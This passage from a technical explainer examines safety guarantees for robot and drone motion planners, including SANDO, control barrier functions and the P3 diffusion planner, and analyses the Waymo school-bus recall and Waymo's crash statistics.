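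| Main cost | About 1 to 36 minutes to certify a plan in the tests | About 2 minutes per verification for a GAN, 2 hours for a diffusion model | Runs on the true system, at least 19 for a 5% failure target |
| Evidence from hardware | One wheeled robot, two tasks | None | None |

SaGe-MP gives the strongest guarantee about a moving robot, but only if its disturbance bounds are right. If engineers estimate those bounds from test drives, they face the same questions as with conformal prediction, such as whether the drives included a wet ramp. Conformal tightening makes its dependence on the test drives explicit, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Certified guidance accounts for uncertain dynamics only if its specification includes a margin for them. All three methods take the obstacle positions as given.

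SaGe-MP and conformal tightening allow a check while the robot is moving, because both predict the maximum distance it should stray from the plan. In the wheel example, the deviation should be no more than about 4.1 cm from the sixth step onwards. If the robot finds it is 6 cm from the plan at step 20, either its wheels have slipped by more than the assumed 2 cm or its controller is not working as modelled, and it can stop. But the robot measures this deviation with its own sensors, so if it misjudges its position by 6 cm, it may appear to be exactly on the plan.

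## Robots among unseen and moving obstacles

A robot in a hospital corridor needs more than a list of obstacle positions to plan its path, because people move and someone may push a trolley out of a doorway the robot cannot see into. Its planner can avoid every place an obstacle could reach. This protects the robot only if it detects obstacles early enough, and too much caution can leave it with no path.

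*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner that works this way. The planner finds paths with conventional optimization instead of a learned generator, but its safety theorem lists assumptions that a learned planner would also need.

### Blocking every place an obstacle could reach

An obstacle that never moves faster than v is at most v·t away from its present position after t seconds. SANDO divides each plan into periods of equal length Δ, five of them in most of its tests. For the nth period, it enlarges every moving obstacle by

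v · n · Δ,

which is the distance the obstacle could cover by the end of that period. If v is 1.5 m/s and each period lasts 0.4 seconds, the enlargement is 0.6 m in the first period and 3 m in the last.

Suppose a person with a radius of 0.3 m stands in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, and a robot with the same radius has to pass. The walls keep the robot's centre within 1.7 m of the middle of the corridor.

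| Time after planning | Enlargement | Distance the robot's centre must keep | Room to pass on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.4 to 0.8 s | 1.2 m | 1.8 m | none |
| 0.8 to 1.2 s | 1.8 m | 2.4 m | none |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 2.4 m | 3.0 m | none |
| 1.6 to 2.0 s | 3.0 m | 3.6 m | none |

The robot would have to pass the person within 0.4 seconds, but it can never get close enough to do so because every plan has to end at least 3.6 m from the person. It would therefore wait for as long as the person stands there, even though there is 1.7 m of free floor on either side. SANDO avoids such a standstill by reclassifying objects that stay in one place as static and not enlarging them for possible movement, but the person may start walking again.

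Some earlier planners apply the largest enlargement, here 3 m, to the whole plan. Kondo and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, with ten runs at each of three obstacle densities. With SANDO's gradual enlargement, the drone reached its goal in all 30 runs. With the full enlargement throughout, it succeeded in 9 runs among 50 obstacles, all 10 among 100 and 3 among 200. Both versions knew exactly where every obstacle was, so the extra failures came from caution rather than poor sensing.

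A faster drone completes each part of its path sooner, which gives the obstacles less time to move, so the planner enlarges them less. Slowing down can therefore make a feasible plan harder to find.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

SANDO builds each plan from smooth curves, one per period, each defined by four control points. Such a curve always stays within the smallest convex region that contains its control points. The optimizer places all four points in a convex region that no enlarged obstacle overlaps, so the whole curve avoids the obstacles. This covers every moment of the plan, whereas the multi-robot plans left gaps between time steps.

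The theorem states that the drone's body will not touch a moving obstacle before the plan ends, under these assumptions:

1. No obstacle moves faster than a known limit.
2. The estimated centre of each obstacle is within a known distance ε of the true centre along each axis.
3. The estimated size of each obstacle is at least its true size.
4. The drone follows its plan exactly.
5. Any moving obstacle that the drone is not yet tracking lies entirely in space the drone has not yet observed.

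The first four assumptions are enough for the theorem to cover obstacles that the drone is tracking. Adding the fifth extends the theorem to obstacles that the drone is not tracking, provided that the planner also enlarges the edges of unseen space.

Errors in position and size can partly offset each other. Along each axis, the proof requires only that

centre error + true half-length ≤ estimated half-length + ε.

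Suppose someone pushes a 1.8 m long stretcher straight towards the drone. The sensor sees only the front, and the program estimates a length of 0.6 m. With ε = 0.3 m, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 m, but the true half-length is 0.9 m. The box is therefore 0.3 m too short at each end, even if the estimated centre is correct. Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that their size estimate can fail this way for long objects seen end-on.

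### From exact positions to onboard sensing

In the main simulated test, the drone crossed a 100-by-40-metre area where about two thirds of the obstacles were cubes moving along looping paths. SANDO received each obstacle's exact current position and assumed speed limits above the obstacles' actual top speeds. This setup guaranteed that the theorem's assumptions about obstacles held, and the only information the planner lacked was how the obstacles would move in the future.

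Kondo and colleagues then repeated the test with only a simulated forward-facing depth camera that had a narrow field of view. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded. EGO-Swarm2 is an existing planner that penalizes collisions without forbidding them, and it also received the obstacles' exact future paths.

| Obstacles | EGO-Swarm2, exact positions and future paths | SANDO, exact positions | SANDO, camera only |
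|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 200 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Ten successes in ten runs put a 95 percent upper bound of 25.9 percent on the failure rate, so the perfect scores alone are weak evidence. The proof supports them, but it does not apply to the camera test. The main cause of failure there was that the drone often detected obstacles too late to avoid them. SANDO also used ε = 0, which left no allowance for errors in the estimated positions. A larger ε might have prevented some collisions, but not those with obstacles the drone had not detected.

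The paper reports a constraint violation rate of 0 percent for the camera test with 200 obstacles, although 6 of the 10 runs failed. The violation rate covers only the limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). Collisions are reflected only in the success rate.

The team also flew a real drone 18 times, using only its onboard laser scanner to detect obstacles. Six flights had static obstacles, and the other 12 had either one or five moving obstacles, mostly foam shapes on wheeled platforms that moved at about 0.5 m/s. No flight ended in a collision, so the upper bound on the failure rate for the 12 flights with moving obstacles is 22.1 percent.

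Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem did not strictly hold in these flights. They set ε to 0.3 m, but the estimated obstacle position was off by 0.29 to 0.43 m on average in the four flights where a motion-capture system could measure the error. The drone also deviated from its plans, typically by 0.21 to 0.57 m. It probably stayed safe because the enlargement assumes that an obstacle heads for the drone at top speed, which the obstacles seldom did. The assumed speed limit for obstacles was 0.6 m/s, less than half of normal walking speed, so a person hurrying across the room would have broken the first assumption as well.

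In one flight, the drone nearly hit an obstacle that it had identified as moving only 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. At that point, their centres were an estimated 0.34 m apart. Given their estimated sizes, they should have touched, so the estimates must have been wrong. Once SANDO started enlarging the obstacle, so little free space remained that 78 percent of its replanning attempts failed over the next 2.5 seconds, compared with 6.6 percent during the rest of the flight.

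### How fast to drive towards unseen space

A robot's map usually contains areas that no sensor has observed yet, such as the space behind a corner. If the planner treats them as free, the robot may go round the corner at full speed and hit an obstacle there. If the planner treats them as occupied, the robot must always be able to stop before the edge of what it has seen.

This second choice limits its speed. Let the robot travel at speed v, take r seconds to react and then brake at a constant rate a. During the reaction time it covers v·r. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

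d = v·r + v²/(2a).

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², this is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed for a given view:

v = √(a²r² + 2ad) − a·r.

If the robot can see only 0.7 m ahead, it must slow down to about 1.3 m/s.

This rule assumes that hidden obstacles are stationary. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m. The robot therefore needs a clear view of 3.2 m to come to rest before they meet. Even then, the person may walk into the stopped robot.

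SANDO treats unseen space as free when it searches for a rough route, because otherwise it could never plan a route into a new area. When it computes the actual flight path, it treats unseen space as occupied and enlarges the edges of that space as if an obstacle might come out at top speed. If the route enters unseen space, SANDO chooses an intermediate goal at a safe distance and waits for its sensors to reveal more. With a 2-second plan and an assumed obstacle speed of 1.5 m/s, that distance is 3 m plus the drone's radius. A building with many doorways may have few places that far from unseen space.

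The fifth assumption can also fail in space the robot has already observed. A trolley standing by the wall is mapped as a static object. When someone starts pushing it, it is neither in unseen space nor tracked as a moving obstacle, so the theorem does not cover it until the tracker detects the movement. Kondo and colleagues identify this gap and attribute the close approach in their flight to it. A similar gap may exist behind the drone, because their map counts space as unknown only if the sensors have never observed it. A person could therefore walk unnoticed into an area that the drone saw earlier but no longer has in view.

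### When a safe plan leaves no safe next plan

Robots replan many times per second because new information keeps arriving. A planner is recursively feasible if having a feasible plan now guarantees having one at the next replanning step. Without this property, a robot can follow a series of feasible plans into a state where no feasible plan exists.

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.5 m away, and its planner looks only 0.5 seconds ahead. Driving straight on for 0.5 seconds covers 1 m and touches nothing, so the plan is feasible. But the robot is then 0.5 m from the wall and needs at least 1 m to stop, so every possible next plan ends in a collision.

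The usual remedy is to require that every plan end with the robot at rest. If the planner later finds no better plan, the robot can complete the old one and stand still. This works if all obstacles are static and the map is accurate. SANDO applies the same rule among moving obstacles. Its theorem guarantees the drone's safety only until the plan ends, and someone may walk into the stopping place a second later. Kondo and colleagues therefore do not claim recursive feasibility. In their flights with five moving obstacles, the drone never went more than 0.7 seconds without a new plan, and it never reached the end of an old one.

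They point out that other planners achieve recursive feasibility by planning up to a fixed end time. Suppose the end time is 10 seconds from now. A person walking at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 15 m by then. One second later, the person has moved at most 1.5 m and can cover at most 13.5 m more. The old plan already avoided every place they can still reach, so the rest of it remains safe. If the planner instead always plans 10 seconds ahead, the next plan has to cover an extra second that the old one did not.

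A fixed end time does not suit long trips. For a ten-minute delivery, the planner would have to enlarge the region the person might occupy by 900 m. Another approach lets the robot move away from approaching obstacles, but it requires open space and a robot faster than everything around it.

### Control barrier functions

A robot can also have a safety filter, a program that checks each command just before the robot carries it out and changes it as little as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function h. It resembles the barrier function in the previous section, but with the sign reversed: a value of zero or more means that the robot can still stay safe from its current state. The filter allows only commands for which

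rate of change of h ≥ −k·h,

where k is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts with a positive value therefore keeps h from becoming negative, as long as a permitted command always exists.

For a robot that drives straight at a wall and can change its speed instantly, h can be the distance to the wall minus a margin of 0.3 m. h falls at the robot's speed s, so the filter enforces s ≤ k·h. With k = 2 per second and h = 0.5 m, the limit is 1 m/s. If the planner outputs 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s.

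For a robot that needs time to brake, h must also account for stopping distance, as in h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall. If the robot is 0.9 m from the wall, moving at v = 2 m/s and braking at a = 2 m/s², then h = −0.1 m, which means it can no longer avoid hitting the wall even though it hasn't hit it yet.

For more complicated robots, a good h is hard to find, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *CN-CBF*, train a network for a single moving obstacle and combine its values for all nearby obstacles. The network can only subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle, so even a badly trained one cannot classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. It may still misjudge how early the robot has to brake.

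#### Negative values without a collision

The proof that h stays nonnegative assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer holds each command for a short time before it calculates the next. With k = 10 per second and h = 0.1 m, the filter in the first wall example permits a speed of 1 m/s. If the computer holds this command for 0.2 seconds, the robot moves 0.2 m, and h drops to −0.1 m.

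This also happened in the simulations in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026). In every group of tests, some barrier value became negative, and between one and seven runs per group entered the padding around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm. None of the 576 runs with a simulated four-rotor drone ended in a collision, but the drone had an additional check for discrete time steps and an emergency brake. Without the check, 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision. According to the paper, its results depend on the check and the brake, which are uncertified, as well as on the barrier function.

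Hardware tests show the same effect. In one of Derajić and colleagues' tests of CN-CBF on real robots, the value became slightly negative, and a safety buffer prevented a collision. The later *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) presents a method for training barrier functions for more complex robots and reports ten trials of a mobile robot among pedestrians. The value was again negative for brief periods, but the robot hit nobody. Ten trials without a collision are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision rate of up to 25.9 percent.

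In theory, the barrier function prevents collisions, but in these tests the padding around the obstacles also helped prevent them. An engineer who relied on the proof and removed the padding could cause a collision.

In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), by contrast, the value stayed positive in all three real flights around nine static obstacles. The filter ran 250 times per second, so it held each command for only 4 milliseconds. The value was lowest, at 0.003, when the drone was about 5.5 cm from the modelled boundary of a tree. These flights also had padding, because the model made the tree larger than it was, which kept the propellers clear of the leaves.

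#### Obstacles that appear suddenly

A new obstacle can suddenly make h negative. Suppose the robot drives down an empty corridor at 2 m/s, and a door opens 0.9 m ahead. By the braking formula, h drops to −0.1 m, and no command can prevent the collision. Derajić and colleagues therefore require that a newly observed obstacle not make the robot's current state unsafe. They say that a sensor with a large enough field of view can ensure this "to some extent". For a static obstacle, this requirement is the same as the stopping-distance rule.

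Their filter also needs each obstacle's velocity, which it calculates from two successive positions. If the observations are 0.1 seconds apart and the measured movement is off by 5 cm, the velocity is off by 0.5 m/s. When an obstacle first appears, the filter has only one position and can't calculate a velocity.

In *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, Smaili and Berkane (2025) designed filters for robots with a limited sensing range. An ordinary filter requires the value of h everywhere, but theirs apply no constraint for an obstacle until it comes within range. The first design multiplies the filter's condition by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the obstacle approaches. But multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change which commands satisfy it, so the full condition applies as soon as the factor is above zero, and the command may change abruptly. The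 second design replaces the condition with a penalty that grows gradually.

Smaili and Berkane prove that both designs keep h nonnegative, but the proof assumes no limit on how strongly the robot can change its motion. A real robot that needs 1.4 m to stop but senses only 1 m ahead would still crash. The filters also assume exact knowledge of everything within range, so they don't account for an obstacle hidden behind a pillar. Smaili and Berkane tested the second design only in simulation, with one circular obstacle.

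### Diffusion planners that keep earlier plans

A diffusion planner can account for a new obstacle without retraining. DPCC, whose padding closed off narrow gaps in an earlier comparison, projects each plan onto the current constraints. The robot carries out the first action, then generates a new plan from fresh noise, so one plan may pass an obstacle on the left and the next on the right. Each plan is feasible, but a robot that keeps switching between them can drive straight at the obstacle until it can no longer get round either side.

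*P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) keeps a set of candidate plans. After each action, it removes the completed step from every plan, adds moderate noise and denoises the plans again. During denoising, it duplicates plans with small predicted violations and drops those with large ones. The robot then carries out the first action of the plan with the smallest violation.

They added obstacles or forbidden regions to simulated tasks after training. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal without a violation, averaged over five trained models. "Projection" is their version of the DPCC approach. "Fresh set" selects among candidates as P3 does, but generates all of them from noise at every step.

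| Method | Robot arm, cluttered | Large maze, narrow | Medium maze, direct route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint handling | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Projection | 46% | 91% | 11% |
| DiRecT | 28% | 98% | 12% |
| Fresh set | 48% | 51% | 0% |
| P3 | 99% | 85% | 21% |

P3 was far better in the cluttered task, where the robot had to get past four forbidden regions and each plan was too short to cover all of them. Projection changed sides 12.4 times per trial there, versus 7.7 for P3. In the large maze, each plan was long enough to span the obstacles, and correcting a single plan worked better. In the medium maze, the only permitted route was a detour that the model rarely proposed, and P3 failed in 79 percent of trials.

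Keeping old plans helps when a good route is rare. If only 1 percent of fresh plans take it, the planner needs 69 of them for an even chance of finding it at least once. But old plans can be a disadvantage when the constraints change, for example if all the stored plans pass a pillar on the left and someone parks a trolley there. At the three tested positions where the left and right routes were clearly separate, adding moderate noise to stored plans made them change sides at most 3 percent as often as starting from scratch did.

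P3 can therefore replace some of its stored plans with fresh ones. If a tenth of fresh plans pass on the right and P3 draws four independently, it has a 34 percent chance of drawing at least one such plan at that step. Without this replacement, P3 succeeded in 88 percent of trials in another robot-arm task, compared with 97 percent for the fresh set.

If every candidate violates a constraint, P3 still executes the one with the smallest violation. Simsir and colleagues do not claim that the executed path is safe. A robot among people would need an additional rule to stop in this case.

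Computing time also matters more when obstacles move. In the large maze, P3 took 93 milliseconds per step, DiRecT 467 milliseconds and projection 27 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 14 cm, 70 cm and 40 m in those times. The tests did not penalize slow planning in this way because the forbidden regions never moved.

In these tests, the planners that handled constraints also knew the exact outline of every added region from the first step of each trial. The constraints were new to the model but did not change during a trial, so the results do not show how quickly P3 would react to a trolley that appears halfway through. If a detector takes half a second to report the trolley, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another metre on plans that are feasible only for the outdated map. CN-CBF and the filters by Smaili and Berkane likewise assume accurate information about an obstacle as soon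 as it is in range. SANDO reserves space for obstacles it has not seen, but in one of its 12 flights among moving obstacles, it was late to recognize one.

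## Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that drive among schoolchildren, whereas SANDO's real test flights took place among foam shapes on wheeled platforms. When a school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Drivers, including Waymo's driverless cars, must then stop and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, a school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases in which Waymo's cars broke this rule.

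Here e is the street, with the bus and its signals. The described environment ê is the car's information about the street, including any answer it receives from a remote human assistant.

### The record up to November 2026

Waymo gave the most detailed account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. In the first case Waymo knew of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm.

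On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came from a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, describes the incident.

Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district sent the company a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), in which it reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 per week. Five had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and in one a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m.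 and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

Those five violations do not prove that the fix failed, because the cars involved may not have had it yet. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest to 14 November, three days before the last cars received the fix, and the letter does not identify the software in each car. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence that the fix failed, because every affected car had it by then. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* described a video of that violation, in which the bus had its red lights on for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it.

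Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall documented the fix without changing the cars. More violations followed in Austin on 12 January, 14 January and 25 March 2026.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. As of 20 November 2026, the query was still open, and NHTSA had not concluded that the fix had failed.

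The total number of incidents is not public. NHTSA's filing treats it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on an unsigned news site. If NHTSA counted all 19 violations in the Austin letter, at least 20 more must have followed the fix, but it may have counted a different set.

### Why the cars drove on

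A car can pass a stopped school bus because it does not recognize the bus or its signals, because it recognizes them but fails to apply the rule, or because a person gives it wrong information. The public record contains clear examples of the last two.

| Violations | What the car did | Explanation on record |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Stopped, then drove around the bus | None specific to this case |
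| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | Software decided it was in the way |
| Austin, 1 December 2025 | Passed after the lights had been on for nearly a minute | None |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped and asked for help, then drove on | Remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
| Austin, 25 March 2026 | Passed while the bus was loading or unloading | None |

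The 12 citations concern the fault that led to the recall. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such violations before the August release, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The software had identified the bus in these cases, so better cameras would not have helped.

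The case of 12 January was different. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out, but an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus.

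The taxi's first reaction was correct, but the assistant's wrong answer introduced an error into ê. Driving on would have been permissible on a street without an active school bus. The NTSB's preliminary account does not state why the software needed to ask, what the assistant could see, why the assistant answered "No", or whether the car's own sensors could have overridden the answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

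There is less evidence that the cars fail to detect the bus. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Hafezizadeh, an Austin district official, says that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign and that some do not stop before approaching it. A car that never stops may have missed the signals, recognized them too late or wrongly decided that it could go. Video from outside the car cannot show which of these happened. Neither NHTSA's filings nor the NTSB's account attributes a particular violation to a failure to detect the bus.

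The recalled fault may not explain every early case either. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release had another cause.

### Whether the rule is a hard constraint

Waymo reported that its updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The statement describes the intended behaviour but not how the planner produces it. Public documents do not show whether the planner enforces the rule as a hard constraint, which no other goal can override.

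At least three designs could have produced the recalled fault. In the first, the planner minimizes the total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for passing an active school bus and 8 points per second for blocking a priority vehicle. If the planner predicts that waiting would block the bus for 15 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 120 points, so the car drives on. In the second, the planner ranks its rules and puts the one about priority vehicles first. In the third, stopping for the bus is a hard constraint with an exception for cars that are in the way, and the software applies the exception wrongly.

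Removing the conflicting goal or exception would prevent this fault in all three designs. But even a hard constraint with no exceptions would not have stopped the taxi on 12 January if the software used the assistant's answer to decide whether the constraint applied. A final check of the planned movement would also have approved it if the check relied on the same answer.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo believed its approach complied with the law.

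### Waymo's crash statistics

In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed to the company's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo publishes crash-rate comparisons on its website. The figures below cover 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

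| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |

The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road as Waymo's cars, excluding freeways. Waymo took their crashes from police records and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the difference in the last row would be about 73 percent.

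Waymo calculates 95 percent confidence intervals to show how much chance could have affected the results. Its rates for serious crashes correspond to three crashes, and about 38 would be expected at the human rate. For a count of three, an exact 95 percent Poisson interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is exact, the interval for the reduction is 77 to 98 percent.

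The figures for Austin alone are much less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in 10.7 million miles there, a 100 percent reduction from the human rate. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had a 14.5 percent chance of having none.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found fewer crashes overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small.

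Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 and include Atlanta. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82 percent fewer with any injury. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so these results may not apply to other roads.

### How both records can be true

None of the violations in the recall led to a collision, so they added nothing to the crash statistics. A car that illegally passes a school bus hits a child only if a child is in its way and the car fails to brake in time. If this happened in one illegal pass out of 1,000, fifty passes would add an average of 0.05 injury crashes to the roughly 121 in Waymo's figures up to December 2025. The crash rate would barely change even though the cars had repeatedly exposed children to an avoidable danger.

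The rate per mile also doesn't show how often the cars fail when they meet a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars committed 19 violations in Austin over the 10.7 million miles they drove there up to December 2025, or about 1.8 per million miles. If they met 10,000 stopped school buses in that time, they illegally passed 0.19 percent of them, and if they met 1,000, they illegally passed 1.9 percent. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but its public filings don't include that count.

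A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers on this rule would also require the number of stopped school buses each group encountered. Hafezizadeh estimated that all vehicles together made a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin district. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the taxi. People therefore break the rule often, but they also drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does.

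Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, disputes the way Waymo compares itself with human drivers. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that the violations probably also happen where school buses have no cameras to record them. A software fault can also affect thousands of cars at once, unlike one driver's bad habit. Repeated violations with the same cause are easier to prevent than thousands of separate human mistakes, so a better average than human drivers is a weak reason to tolerate them.

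### How many miles show that deaths are rare

The 3/n bound also applies to miles driven. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet must drive about 3/λ miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than λ per mile.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US rate at that time was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the result is

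3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles.

If one death occurs on the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are clearly safer than people would take even more miles, unless their true death rate is very low.

Waymo's total mileage rose from about 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to about 270 million at the end of June, or roughly 3.8 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 72 weeks. The total is now close to 275 million, but Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether there were any deaths.

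The relevant sample size for school buses is the number of encounters with a stopped bus, not miles driven. Showing that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March is some evidence of improvement. In the roughly seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November 2025, it received 12 citations related to the recalled fault, or about 1.7 per week. There were roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November 2026. If none brought a citation, the upper bound on the average is 3/20, or 0.15 per week, well below the earlier rate. The comparison assumes that the cars met school buses about as often as before and that school districts continued to detect and report violations. The lack of citations is also not evidence of how the cars behave around buses without cameras.

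### Which miles still count after an update

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The recalled fault first appeared with the August release, so even a perfect record with school buses up to then would not have shown how the cars would behave in September.

The strictest response is to count only miles driven with the current software. This is feasible for serious crashes. To show that they are no more frequent than the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles, Waymo would need to drive a new release about 13.6 million miles without one, which would take three and a half weeks at the fleet's pace in spring 2026. To show the same for deaths, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 72 weeks, without fixing any faults it discovered in that time.

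Developers therefore need to show why some earlier miles still count. They can replay recorded encounters through the new software and compare its decisions with the old ones, or install an update in a few cars first. They can also argue that a change to one part of the software does not affect another. The August release shows how that argument can fail. Engineers changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

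A crash rate averaged over many releases is still useful evidence about how well the company develops and monitors its software, but it can hide a fault in one release. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for the software version in every car involved in a school-bus incident, and for every relevant change since March 2020. This request resembles Srivastava's proposal that each piece of evidence be labeled with the configuration it came from.

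### Operating conditions and unknown hazards

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association. A Level 4 car drives without human intervention, but only within its operational design domain, which NHTSA defines as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to work. These can include the area, the weather, the time of day and the type of road.

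Companies can narrow this domain while they look for a fix. One 2026 recall covered Waymo software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps before it had a permanent remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA, because of another fault that could take cars into closed construction zones on freeways.

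The Austin district's demand would have removed about eight hours of the day from the domain. According to the district, Waymo refused. It kept operating when children were most likely to be getting on and off buses, and relied on its software fix.

A limit on the domain also works only if the system can tell whether it is inside that domain. Checking a time limit takes little more than a clock, but a rule against entering flooded roads requires the car or its operator to recognize the flood, so an error in ê can make this protection fail too.

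Even inside the domain, a car can meet a situation its developers did not foresee. ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though no component is broken. The cause may be a gap in the specification, a limit of a sensor or algorithm, or a foreseeable way of using the system. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards and test their solutions. They must also look for unknown hazards, give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep monitoring the system in use.

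The fault behind the recall fits this description. Developers knew that cars would meet stopped school buses, but apparently not that the new predictions could cause a waiting car's software to classify the car as in the way. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case in September, and the hazard became known in October, when an analysis identified the cause. The standard does not require proof that no unknown hazards remain, which no finite number of miles driven could provide.

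### How regulators use evidence from the road

NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation based on a single media report. It reasoned that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before. In November 2025, Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, asked Waymo whether it would pause operations at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka 2025). The formal information request of 3 December required video and an explanation of the software's decision for each incident, with fines of up to $27,874 per day for failing to answer.

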